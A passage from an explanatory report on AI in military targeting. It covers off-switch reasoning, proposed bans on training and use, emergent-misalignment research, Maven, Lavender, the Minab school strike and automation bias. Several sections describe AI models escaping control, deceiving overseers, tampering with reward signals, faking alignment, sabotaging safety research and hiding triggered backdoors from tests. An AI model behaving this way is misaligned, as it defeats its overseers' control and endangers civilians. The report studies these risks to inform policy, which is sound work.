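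This result comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. If the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting, because the human will stop it only when stopping is better. If the human makes mistakes, waiting is better only if the robot is unsure enough. Their example is a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. A later paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), describes the opposite problem, in which a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is hardly any use.

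The same arithmetic applies to Hadfield-Menell's robot, which is uncertain about what the human wants, and to the weapon in the table, which is uncertain about its target, because in both cases the human's answer contains information that the machine lacks. In Hamilton's story, the operator's answer contained nothing that affected the score, because the drone got points for every missile site it destroyed, whether or not the operator had a good reason to refuse. If a hit earns 10 points and a wrong strike has no penalty, acting alone at confidence p earns an expected 10p points, while asking a reviewer who is right 80% of the time earns 8p, so asking scores lower at any confidence above zero.

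With a heavier penalty for wrong strikes, the system should keep asking at higher levels of confidence, but it should also hold fire more often. If the penalty is 1,000 points, it should ask when it is between about 96% and 99.75% confident, and hold fire below that range. Delay makes asking less worthwhile. If a quarter of targets escape while the reviewer decides, asking at 90% confidence is worth 4.8 points, slightly less than the 5 points for acting alone.

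All of this assumes that the system's confidence is accurate. But a recognition model calibrated where half the objects are tanks is far too confident where only 1 in 100 is. There, a confidence score of 0.95 means about a 16% chance that the object is a tank. The system would calculate an expected 7.5 points for striking without approval, so it would not ask, but those strikes would average about −32 points. A lock that physically prevents an unapproved strike is safer than any of these scoring schemes, provided the system cannot tamper with the lock.

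### Who has proposed a ban

Only a few people have argued against training AI to kill as such, mostly on internet forums, and no state appears to have taken up the idea. In one forum discussion, Lucas Pfeifer called for limits on intelligent lethal machines, which he defined as weapons that pick their own targets and are equipped and programmed specifically to find and kill people. This definition covers drones trained on labelled pictures as well as those trained by reward. Other participants replied that an AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity would not need anyone to build its weapons. Another forum writer addressed the training more directly, arguing that nobody understands misalignment well enough to be sure that teaching an AI to help kill some people won't make it more likely to kill others, but did not draft a rule against it.

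The more formal proposals restrict weapons and their use, not the rewards used in training. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal to governments, gives as one example a ban on deploying and using weapons that kill people "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability", though the campaign does not commit itself to any particular line. Stop Killer Robots' *US Air Force military simulation of AI operated drone* accepted that Hamilton's simulation had never taken place and called for a treaty on human control over the use of force, but not for rules on training. The Future of Life Institute wants to ban autonomous weapons that target humans, however their makers trained them. The negotiating text in Geneva covers learning in use, which is separate from the reward a system had in the laboratory.

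Two legislative proposals would ban AI based on its capabilities. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes that the United States ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* describes a British bill with a similar aim, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law. Neither bill would ban an air-combat program that can only fly and shoot.

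### Banning the reward, the use or the planner

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science*, is the proposal nearest to a ban on a kind of training. It covers long-term planning agents, or LTPAs, which choose their actions by working out how to reach a goal over a long period. It argues that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them. It reasons that such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, whatever its goal, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, explains that testers would have to give an agent a real opportunity to escape human control to find out whether it would.

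An article in The Conversation explains where the incentive might come from, using the example of a box that displays a number for how well the world is going and an agent that gets the number as its reward through a camera. The agent can earn more by controlling what the camera sees than by improving the world. For instance, it could put a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. An advanced enough agent would then use every resource it could get to protect the camera from interference, including by people. In a weapon, the number might be a count of destroyed tanks, and the camera might be a program that assesses damage. The article advises armies not to expect to turn such agents into weapons, because a weapon must be "destructive and directable, not just destructive".

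A simpler version of this has happened. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes a robot arm that people trained by approving videos of it grasping an object. The arm learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Neither a ban on rewards for killing nor a ban on capable planners would prevent this kind of failure, because the arm had no long-term plan and nobody had rewarded it for anything harmful.

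The table applies three possible bans to four systems.

| System | Ban on rewarding kills | Ban on use without meaningful human control | Ban on highly capable long-term planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank-hunting drone trained only on labelled pictures | Allowed | Forbidden if people leave it too much to decide | Allowed |
| Simulated fighter pilot scored for kills and never fielded | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
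| Ship's gun trained with points for intercepted missiles | Allowed if only human deaths count | Allowed if the crew can supervise it | Allowed |
| Very capable campaign planner trained on civilian tasks | Allowed | Allowed while people decide on attacks | Forbidden |

A ban on rewarding systems for kills during training would forbid the simulated pilot, which has harmed no one, and allow the drone, which may kill people without anyone's approval. A ban on use is much better suited to protecting people on the battlefield. If the aim is to prevent a machine from escaping its developers' control, the planner matters most, but a planner rewarded for profits could be as hard to control as one rewarded for kills.

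Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, suggest restricting what an AI may do to reach its goal instead of banning the goal. Negative rights are rights against interference, such as the right not to be killed. Under the proposal, an AI would predict whether a court-like body would find that a plan violated someone's rights, and discard the plan if so. Developers would train it on that body's rulings. If violations were only penalized, enough reward could outweigh the penalty, as it did for the simulated drone that could hit six enemy trucks only by also destroying the civilian car among them. A drone that had to discard plans that violate rights would reject that attack before scoring it.

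A soldier also has a right to life, so applied literally the rule would forbid nearly every attack. Bajgar and Horenovsky set military uses aside for this reason, and suggest that others could adapt the scheme by replacing human rights with humanitarian law. The adapted system would still have to recognize which attacks are lawful. If it rates an attack 97% likely to be lawful, it has to keep or discard it, so somebody must again choose a threshold. It would also need rulings to learn from, and courts have ruled on very few individual strikes.

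### Whether such training spoils a model's wider conduct

The worry about wider conduct mostly concerns large language models, since the same model can advise a commander and write software. It rests on a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further on a narrow task). They used 6,000 examples of programming help in which the answers contained security holes that the user was not told about. The model then gave malicious answers, including some about harming people and taking over the world, to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

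In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with reinforcement learning, which makes their work the closest to a reward for killing. When they rewarded a reasoning model for insecure code or for wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance, it became misaligned on unrelated questions too. Because a reward is a single number for each answer, it gives a model far less information than thousands of written examples do, so they infer that the model already had some representation of a malicious character, which the reward strengthened. In GPT-4o they found an internal pattern of this kind, which they named a "toxic persona", and they could make the model more or less misaligned by strengthening or weakening the pattern.

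The pattern may come from stories. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar patterns in open models to web pages about villains, domination and harmful agents. CNAS suggests that fiction about military AI turning on its operators might likewise affect models used by militaries.

Killing in war may not belong with these examples. A model that hides a security hole betrays the person it is supposed to help, whereas a program that attacks an enemy tank on its commander's orders betrays nobody on its own side. Human writing also describes many soldiers who kill in battle and are kind at home. Training a model to carry out lawful attacks may therefore not teach it that it is a treacherous assistant, but it might teach it that human lives count for little.

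Research on cheating gives some support to the idea that framing matters. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and fake agreement with their training. CNAS reports that when trainers told the model cheating was acceptable, it did not go on to misbehave more generally. An army could similarly tell a model during training that an attack is lawful and authorised by a commander. The protection may be fragile, though. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), a related technique cut misaligned answers from about 20% to 3% in one model, but well-chosen prompts could bring much of the behaviour back.

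An informal experiment came closer to military work. It was posted on a forum in March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. The experimenters made three datasets of 3,000 examples each. Two encouraged disregard for privacy, one weakly and one strongly, and the third encouraged rash independent action when the risks were unclear. They fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on each dataset and asked it unrelated questions. They used another model to score the answers.

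| Training data | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.25% | 74.1 |
| Weak erosion of privacy | 0.25% | 79.0 |
| Strong erosion of privacy | 11.25% | 55.0 |
| Rash autonomy | 0% | 74.3 |

The experimenters presented their work as a warning about both mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but only the strong privacy data had an effect. The rash-autonomy data, which had none, was about acting independently in general, not weapons, so the experiment did not test killing. It is hard to attribute the 0% to the model resisting emergent misalignment, since the same model changed a great deal after training on the strong privacy data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studied what appears to be the same family of models, also found that all four of its models became misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice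 or extreme sports.

The effect looks less uniform in later studies than in the first reports. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models, running each one twice. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, the trainers could have avoided it by stopping early, and the model would have kept at least 90% of its new skill. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that a defence ministry, for example, might cause the problem by accident when it only wanted a model that refused fewer requests. To stop in time, the ministry would have to test for deception and malice throughout training, as well as for skill at the task.

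Training by reward can make models more or less harmful. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that larger models behaved less harmfully in some training environments and more harmfully in others. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that rewarding a model for breaking its rules could override its earlier training in good character, and that the model often reasoned that the rules did not apply. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) found that devoting 5% of a model's reward training to traits such as honesty also made it deceive and cheat less on tests unlike those it had trained on. Wang and colleagues reversed misalignment caused by training on insecure code with only about 200 harmless examples.

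CNAS thinks misalignment may be more likely in military use. War produces situations that the system's training didn't cover, and enemies will try to disrupt the system. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but armed forces need a model that will keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help with violence only when authorised. CNAS also notes that there is little research on whether military settings make models misbehave more. The claim that rewarding a large language model for killing would corrupt its other behaviour is therefore a reasonable suspicion, but nobody has published a direct test of it.

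A simple experiment could test whether rewarding a model for lawful killing makes it malicious. Researchers could take three copies of one large model and reward the first for lawful attacks in a simulator, the second for attacks whose targets include surrendering soldiers, and the third for winning a game without violence. They would then ask all three the same questions, unrelated to the training. If only the second copy became malicious, the danger would come from rewarding crimes, and a ban on rewarding any kill would be much too broad.

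### Games, missile defence and renamed targets

Even if the test found a danger, lawmakers would struggle to write the ban. Millions of people play computer games against programs that try to kill their characters, and researchers use such games to study cooperation and planning. A law that exempted simulations would exempt nearly all the training in question, because it takes place in simulation. Lawmakers could instead ban the reward only when the program is meant for a weapon, but a company could then train a program to fly aircraft in a game and sell it to an air force a year later.

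A ban on rewarding systems for killing people would be hard to apply to air defence. It would allow a program to earn points for intercepting missiles at sea, which few people would object to. But air defences also shoot at piloted aircraft. If the ban covers only rewards that explicitly mention people, a program could still be rewarded for destroying aircraft or tanks with crews inside. If it also covers rewards for destroying occupied targets, the same defensive system may be legal to train against missiles but illegal to train against bombers.

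Developers could also leave kills out of the reward altogether. A program that gets 1,000 points for victory and nothing for a kill will still learn to kill if that is the easiest way to win. The aircraft in *DRG-MAPPO* learned to concentrate their fire on one enemy although the researchers had not explicitly rewarded this. A broader law could forbid any reward that tends to rise when people die, but it would also cover a program rewarded for getting a convoy through an ambush. A program that is penalized for wrong strikes and never rewarded would learn never to fire, so any weapon trained by reward must be rewarded in some way for hitting its targets.

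A ban on all reinforcement learning for weapons would at least be clear. Developers could respond by training programs to copy recordings of human pilots, including their kills. This method uses no rewards, but it might produce a weapon that is just as deadly.

### Checking how a model was trained

Inspectors cannot tell from a finished model what reward it was trained on, because the parameters do not record why training adjusted them. They would need the training code and logs, which armies keep secret. Ukrainian investigators could learn from a captured computer which objects a Russian drone had been trained to attack, but the computer would reveal little about whether its makers had trained it with labelled examples or with rewards. Violations of a ban on use leave more evidence, such as wreckage, videos, witnesses and the strike site.

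Behavioural tests also can't reliably show how a model was trained. CNAS cites an experiment in which models trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared passed standard safety tests. CNAS recommends cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove facts about a model's training without revealing the rest. These could help an army check what its own suppliers have sold it. They are less useful between enemies, since a state can prove that it trained one model properly while concealing another. Training in a simulator is also hard to detect by satellite because it needs no missile range or test flights.

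### Keeping weapons models separate

The evidence on emergent misalignment comes from language models, which are trained on text that includes descriptions of villains, and which can write about any subject. A small program that only converts speeds and angles into steering commands has no other behavior for training to corrupt. An air force could train such a program on simulated kills without affecting the separate model that drafts orders, as long as the two shared no parameters or training data.

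Some armed forces want specialised language models as well. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) argues for closed military models with their own later stages of training, because ordinary models refuse many legitimate questions from soldiers. If training on attacks made such a model deceptive, keeping it separate would protect civilians who use other models, but not the staff officers who rely on it for intelligence summaries and legal checks.

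Separation can also fail later. Developers often train new models on the output of old ones, and Schreiber and Goldstein cite research showing that this can spread misalignment. CNAS warns that a misaligned model that helps build its successor could bias the training data or overlook faults in the new model. It advises agencies to consider buying from at least two independent developers so they can use one company's model to check another's. This check is much less useful if both companies trained their models on the same simulated battles.

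## When the machine advises and a person decides

Many people who would never let a drone choose its own targets accept decision-support software, because an officer can notice a mistake and reject the software's advice, and a court can question the officer afterwards.

But a program that advises can affect far more attacks than a single weapon can. A tank-hunting drone carries one warhead and searches one area until its battery runs down, while a program that draws up target lists can supply every aircraft, ship and missile battery in a campaign. One error in the program's data can therefore send a very large warhead to the wrong building. Whether an advisory program is safer than an autonomous weapon depends mostly on how many of the program's mistakes the reviewers catch.

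### From sensor data to a strike with Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for militants' hideouts. Google worked on it until 2018, when its employees protested and it withdrew, and the data company Palantir took over. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, Palantir's Maven Smart System now mainly generates targets, matches weapons to them and assesses the damage.

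The system first combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and records from older military databases on one map. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that commanders previously had to consult eight or nine systems. If a satellite photographs a long vehicle by the warehouse and an intercepted signal comes from the same spot, the two now appear together.

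Computer-vision models search the images for objects such as the launcher, with the usual weaknesses of recognition software. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. Those models are many years old, and the Pentagon has not published figures for their successors.

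The list of possible targets combines new detections, like the launcher, with database records of buildings that analysts logged long before the war. Intelligence staff also keep a no-strike list of places such as schools, but it protects only the schools that someone has added.

Users can filter the targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. For each target, the system suggests which unit should attack, from what direction and with what munition. Stanley said that commanders can go from identifying a target to attacking it "all from one system".

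Pentagon policy still requires a person to select every target, and a military lawyer advises the commander on the likely consequences of a strike. Once the commander approves, operations staff turn the plan into orders. After the attack, the system reviews the damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes, which includes the launcher again if it survived.

Accounts differ on what large language models add. Klare writes that Anthropic's Claude joined Maven in late 2024 and that commanders can use the two together to generate and rank target lists. Defense One, relying on The Economist's Shashank Joshi, describes Claude as an interface that coordinates the other models and does not itself recommend targets. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* also reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify "points of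 interest" for intelligence officers. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and turned to other companies. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite reports that xAI's Grok generated 2,000 targets in the first days of the Iran war.

A model that only summarises documents can also do harm. Suppose an analyst's old note records that a building no longer belongs to the base next door, and the summary leaves this out. An officer who reads only the summary has no reason to look for the note.

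### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known account of hasty approval comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham of a program called Lavender. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

The sources said Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned from the characteristics of known militants, such as whom they contacted and how often they changed phones. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Early in the war, officers checked several hundred of its choices by hand and found that about 90% had links to the armed groups. Commanders then approved its general use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The sources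 also said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander.

If 10% of 37,000 marks were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The sample check could show how common such errors were, but not which names were wrong. Checking a target's sex would catch an error only if Lavender had marked a woman, so it would miss a man wrongly marked after inheriting a militant's old phone. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours.

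The Israeli army replied that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called the program a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. But in 2023 an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, had told a conference in Tel Aviv that his unit used machine learning to find Hamas squad commanders. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 supported another of the claims, reporting that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike.

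| Claim about Lavender | Army's reply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It scored people as likely militants | It only cross-references intelligence | The officers agree with each other, and the 2023 talk supports them |
| It marked up to 37,000 people | The database is not a list of people approved for attack | Officers' testimony only |
| About 10% of the marks were wrong | The army does not use AI to predict who is a militant | Testimony about an internal check that nobody has published |
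| An officer approved targets in 20 seconds | Analysts must examine each target | Disputed, though the army describes its rule and the officer his practice |
| The army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant | Officers weigh each strike separately | The New York Times found a similar limit in an order |

### The pace of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control, 1,500 air-defence and 1,450 industrial-base targets.

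The public does not know how many people reviewed these targets. Ten teams working around the clock would have had 14,400 minutes a day (10 × 24 × 60), or 14.4 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day. Over the 38 days, the average would have been about 42 minutes per target. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave the same ten teams 36 seconds for each one.

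These figures leave out work done before the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has kept a list of fixed targets in Iran for decades, and that military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If ten teams spent the full 48 hours on the first 1,000 targets, each target would get nearly 29 minutes of one team's time. That may be enough for a bunker that analysts studied last year. A launcher that appeared this morning has had no earlier review. For a building last studied in 2013, the earlier review may be worse than none, because it gives people a reason not to look again.

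Commanders have good reasons to want speed. A mobile launcher can fire at a city and drive away while staff are still comparing images, and an enemy may repair disabled air defences within days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Software can also help protect civilians by comparing thousands of images that analysts would not have time to open. It can detect a new playground at a barracks, for example, which is a sign that children may be there.

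Faster software could also give people more time to think. If a program gathers in one minute the files an analyst used to spend two hours collecting, the analyst can spend the saved time on doubtful cases. But a commander can instead use that time to attack more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that armed forces deploy these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

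The war gives limited support to the idea that faster campaigns are shorter. By July, according to Axios reporting that O'Connor cites, Cooper was telling Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list. But Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The strikes may still have prevented deadly Iranian attacks, though this is hard to measure.

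### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The staff had just heard that the war had begun and were sending the children home. Families told reporters that they had half an hour's notice or less, and many parents had not yet arrived. Most accounts describe two missiles, but Just Security reports three. Boys had classes on the ground floor and girls on the floor above, though many newspapers called it a girls' school.

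Counts of the dead have varied considerably. Iranian state media gave figures such as 168, and a CNN report carried by KEYT quotes them as saying 168 children and 14 adults died. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. On 9 April the Minab prosecutor gave a final figure of 156: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) compared names and family ties across dozens of sources and counted at least 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or under. The later figures are probably the best because they come from lists of names. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that rescuers could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies, which may explain why early totals were too high.

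The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base next door. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off and made it a school, but a database kept by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed it as part of the base. Central Command fired at the coordinates in that database, according to preliminary findings that the New York Times obtained in March. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) notes that recent satellite images showed painted walls, play areas and sports fields. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

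Some people inside the agency knew that its records were old. Woodcock and Dorsey describe a Sky documentary in which a former DIA analyst said the rules required a fresh review of each developed target every three to five years. He said analysts repeatedly warned their superiors about records that had gone much longer without one, and that the superiors accepted the backlog. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said officials had bypassed warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

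AI's role is much less clear. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources also blamed people, saying that AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed target from the old list. But Klare, writing in May, cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. In October Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's nearly finished investigation. According to the summary in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the unpublished report blames flawed intelligence, outdated images and an overreliance on AI.

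These accounts are compatible. The database entry was wrong long before the war, so no AI model had to mistake a school for a barracks. Maven could still have added the entry to a target list for the first day, and officers could have trusted it because it appeared beside a thousand others in the same format. But nobody has published evidence that this happened, and "overreliance" could describe several different failures. The public does not know which program handled the target, what the screen showed, or how long anyone looked at it.

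The same kind of mistake happened before AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but picked the wrong building, and the databases used to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address.

AI might have saved the school. Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed it, and software can do both quickly. The military has programs that compare new images with old ones pixel by pixel. But Albergotti's sources say reviewers usually ask for that comparison after they notice something odd, and officers with an outdated record had little reason to notice anything. The Asser Institute adds that targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt users to verify it, if someone configures them to. Running these checks automatically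 on every building with an old record would have been a better use of AI than making the list longer.

The US government has still not published its findings. Independent investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. In early July, Associated Press (2026) noted that more than 120 days had passed without a final accounting, although the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site. Crust News, citing Bloomberg, reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released it.

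The main official finding since July came in September, when the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It wrote that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department replied that it did not consider the report credible. In law, much depends on what people knew. Marta Bo of the Asser Institute explains that a failure to take precautions is not a war crime by itself, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. The analysts' warnings, if investigators confirm them, would therefore matter more to a court than which software was running.

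### Why reviewers pass wrong targets

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or to take a wrong action because the machine recommended it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both effects in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that alerted them to problems and some without. When the computer failed to report an event that the gauges showed, students with the computer responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges showed was wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

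Professionals also follow wrong advice from machines. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists correctly assessed about 80% of the scans when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced correctly assessed 82% and 46%. Experience helped a lot, but wrong suggestions still misled experts on scans they could probably have read correctly alone.

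Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to war in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answer after seeing advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser's competence was described. A short introductory course might therefore make officers more likely to trust AI too much than no course would, although the participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers.

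These experiments suggest that reviewers often miss errors, but they do not show the rate at which Maven's reviewers miss them. The worked example of a system that flags 95 lawful targets and 198 others shows how much that rate matters. Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of the correct flags.

| Review | Correct flags approved | Wrong flags approved | Share of approved flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
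| None, as with an autonomous weapon | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Reviewer stops 30% of wrong flags | 90 | 139 | 39% |
| Reviewer stops 80% | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Reviewer stops 95% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Even the careless reviewer in the second row prevents 59 wrongful attacks and loses only five lawful targets. If the same software produces the same flags, having a person approve each attack is clearly safer for civilians than letting the weapon attack whatever it flags.

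But commanders may order more attacks when they trust the review, just as they might with more accurate drones. If a commander asks for three times as many flags, the system will produce 285 correct and 594 wrong ones. The careless reviewer will approve about 416 of the wrong ones, more than twice as many as the autonomous weapon would have attacked. The reviewer may also become more careless, with only a third of the time to check each flag.

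The table also assumes that a careful reviewer could detect any of the mistakes. Suppose 50 of the 198 wrong flags come from outdated records, and the reviewer checks them against the same records. All 50 will pass. If the reviewer stops 80% of the other 148, about 30 of those will pass too, for a total of about 80 instead of 40. Any officer who checked the Minab record only against the DIA's database would have missed the error in the same way, even with an extra hour to check.

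Sometimes the software correctly detects something, and people misjudge what the detection means. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes a 2019 night raid by US special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. On his account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people still had to work out in the dark, during a raid, who was in it.

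### Somalia before and after Maven

If better information made strikes safer, records of civilian deaths might show it. In *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Airwars looked at Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. Airwars collects local reports of each alleged US strike and counts the minimum number of civilians killed. Bot Mutiny summarises the results for the two years before Maven's introduction and the two years after.

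| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

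Maven could have contributed to both, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. But the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. His administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Looser rules would likely produce more strikes and more deaths per strike even without AI.

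The comparison is also harder because the rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes nine months under the looser rules. Comparing those nine months with the period after December 2017 would be more informative, though there might be too few strikes to learn much. The Pentagon also rarely says which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without Maven.

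The study therefore doesn't show that Maven killed anyone, and the Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed. It also can't rule out that Maven saved some people whom the looser rules would otherwise have endangered. But it counts against confident claims that AI has already made American strikes safer. Palantir told the Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the Somali figures don't support that.

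### When approval is a decision

An approval is a real decision if the reviewer could have found something that would have led them to refuse. The time a reviewer needs depends on the target. Thirty seconds may be enough to check a launcher on an empty road with its missile raised. For a building listed in a ten-year-old record, the reviewer needs a recent image, a search for what stands there now, and perhaps a call to someone who knows the town.

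If that check takes a team two hours, ten teams working around the clock can check 120 such targets a day. A commander who wants 1,000 a day needs more teams, earlier reviews that are still valid, or faster ways to check. Otherwise most of the approvals will be formalities, even if conscientious officers give them. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Woodcock and Dorsey warn that operators end up ratifying the software's choices when they should be questioning the intelligence behind them.

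Reviewers also have to be free to reject targets. An officer who rejects one has to explain why an enemy site is still standing, while an officer who approves it can cite the machine's recommendation. If superiors count strikes but not the mistakes reviewers prevent, most officers will learn to approve.

Armies could test their reviewers by planting known schools and clinics among the proposed targets, with a lock to make sure that none reaches a weapon. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by inserting pictures of guns into X-ray images and recording how many the staff catch. If reviewers stopped only 30% of the planted targets, commanders would know that the review was poor. The proportion of all targets that reviewers refuse is a weaker measure, because a low figure could mean either a careless reviewer or a list with few mistakes.

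Checks after the attack matter as well. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors. He thinks the greatest risk is that nobody assesses the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. He also said that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and so don't get them.

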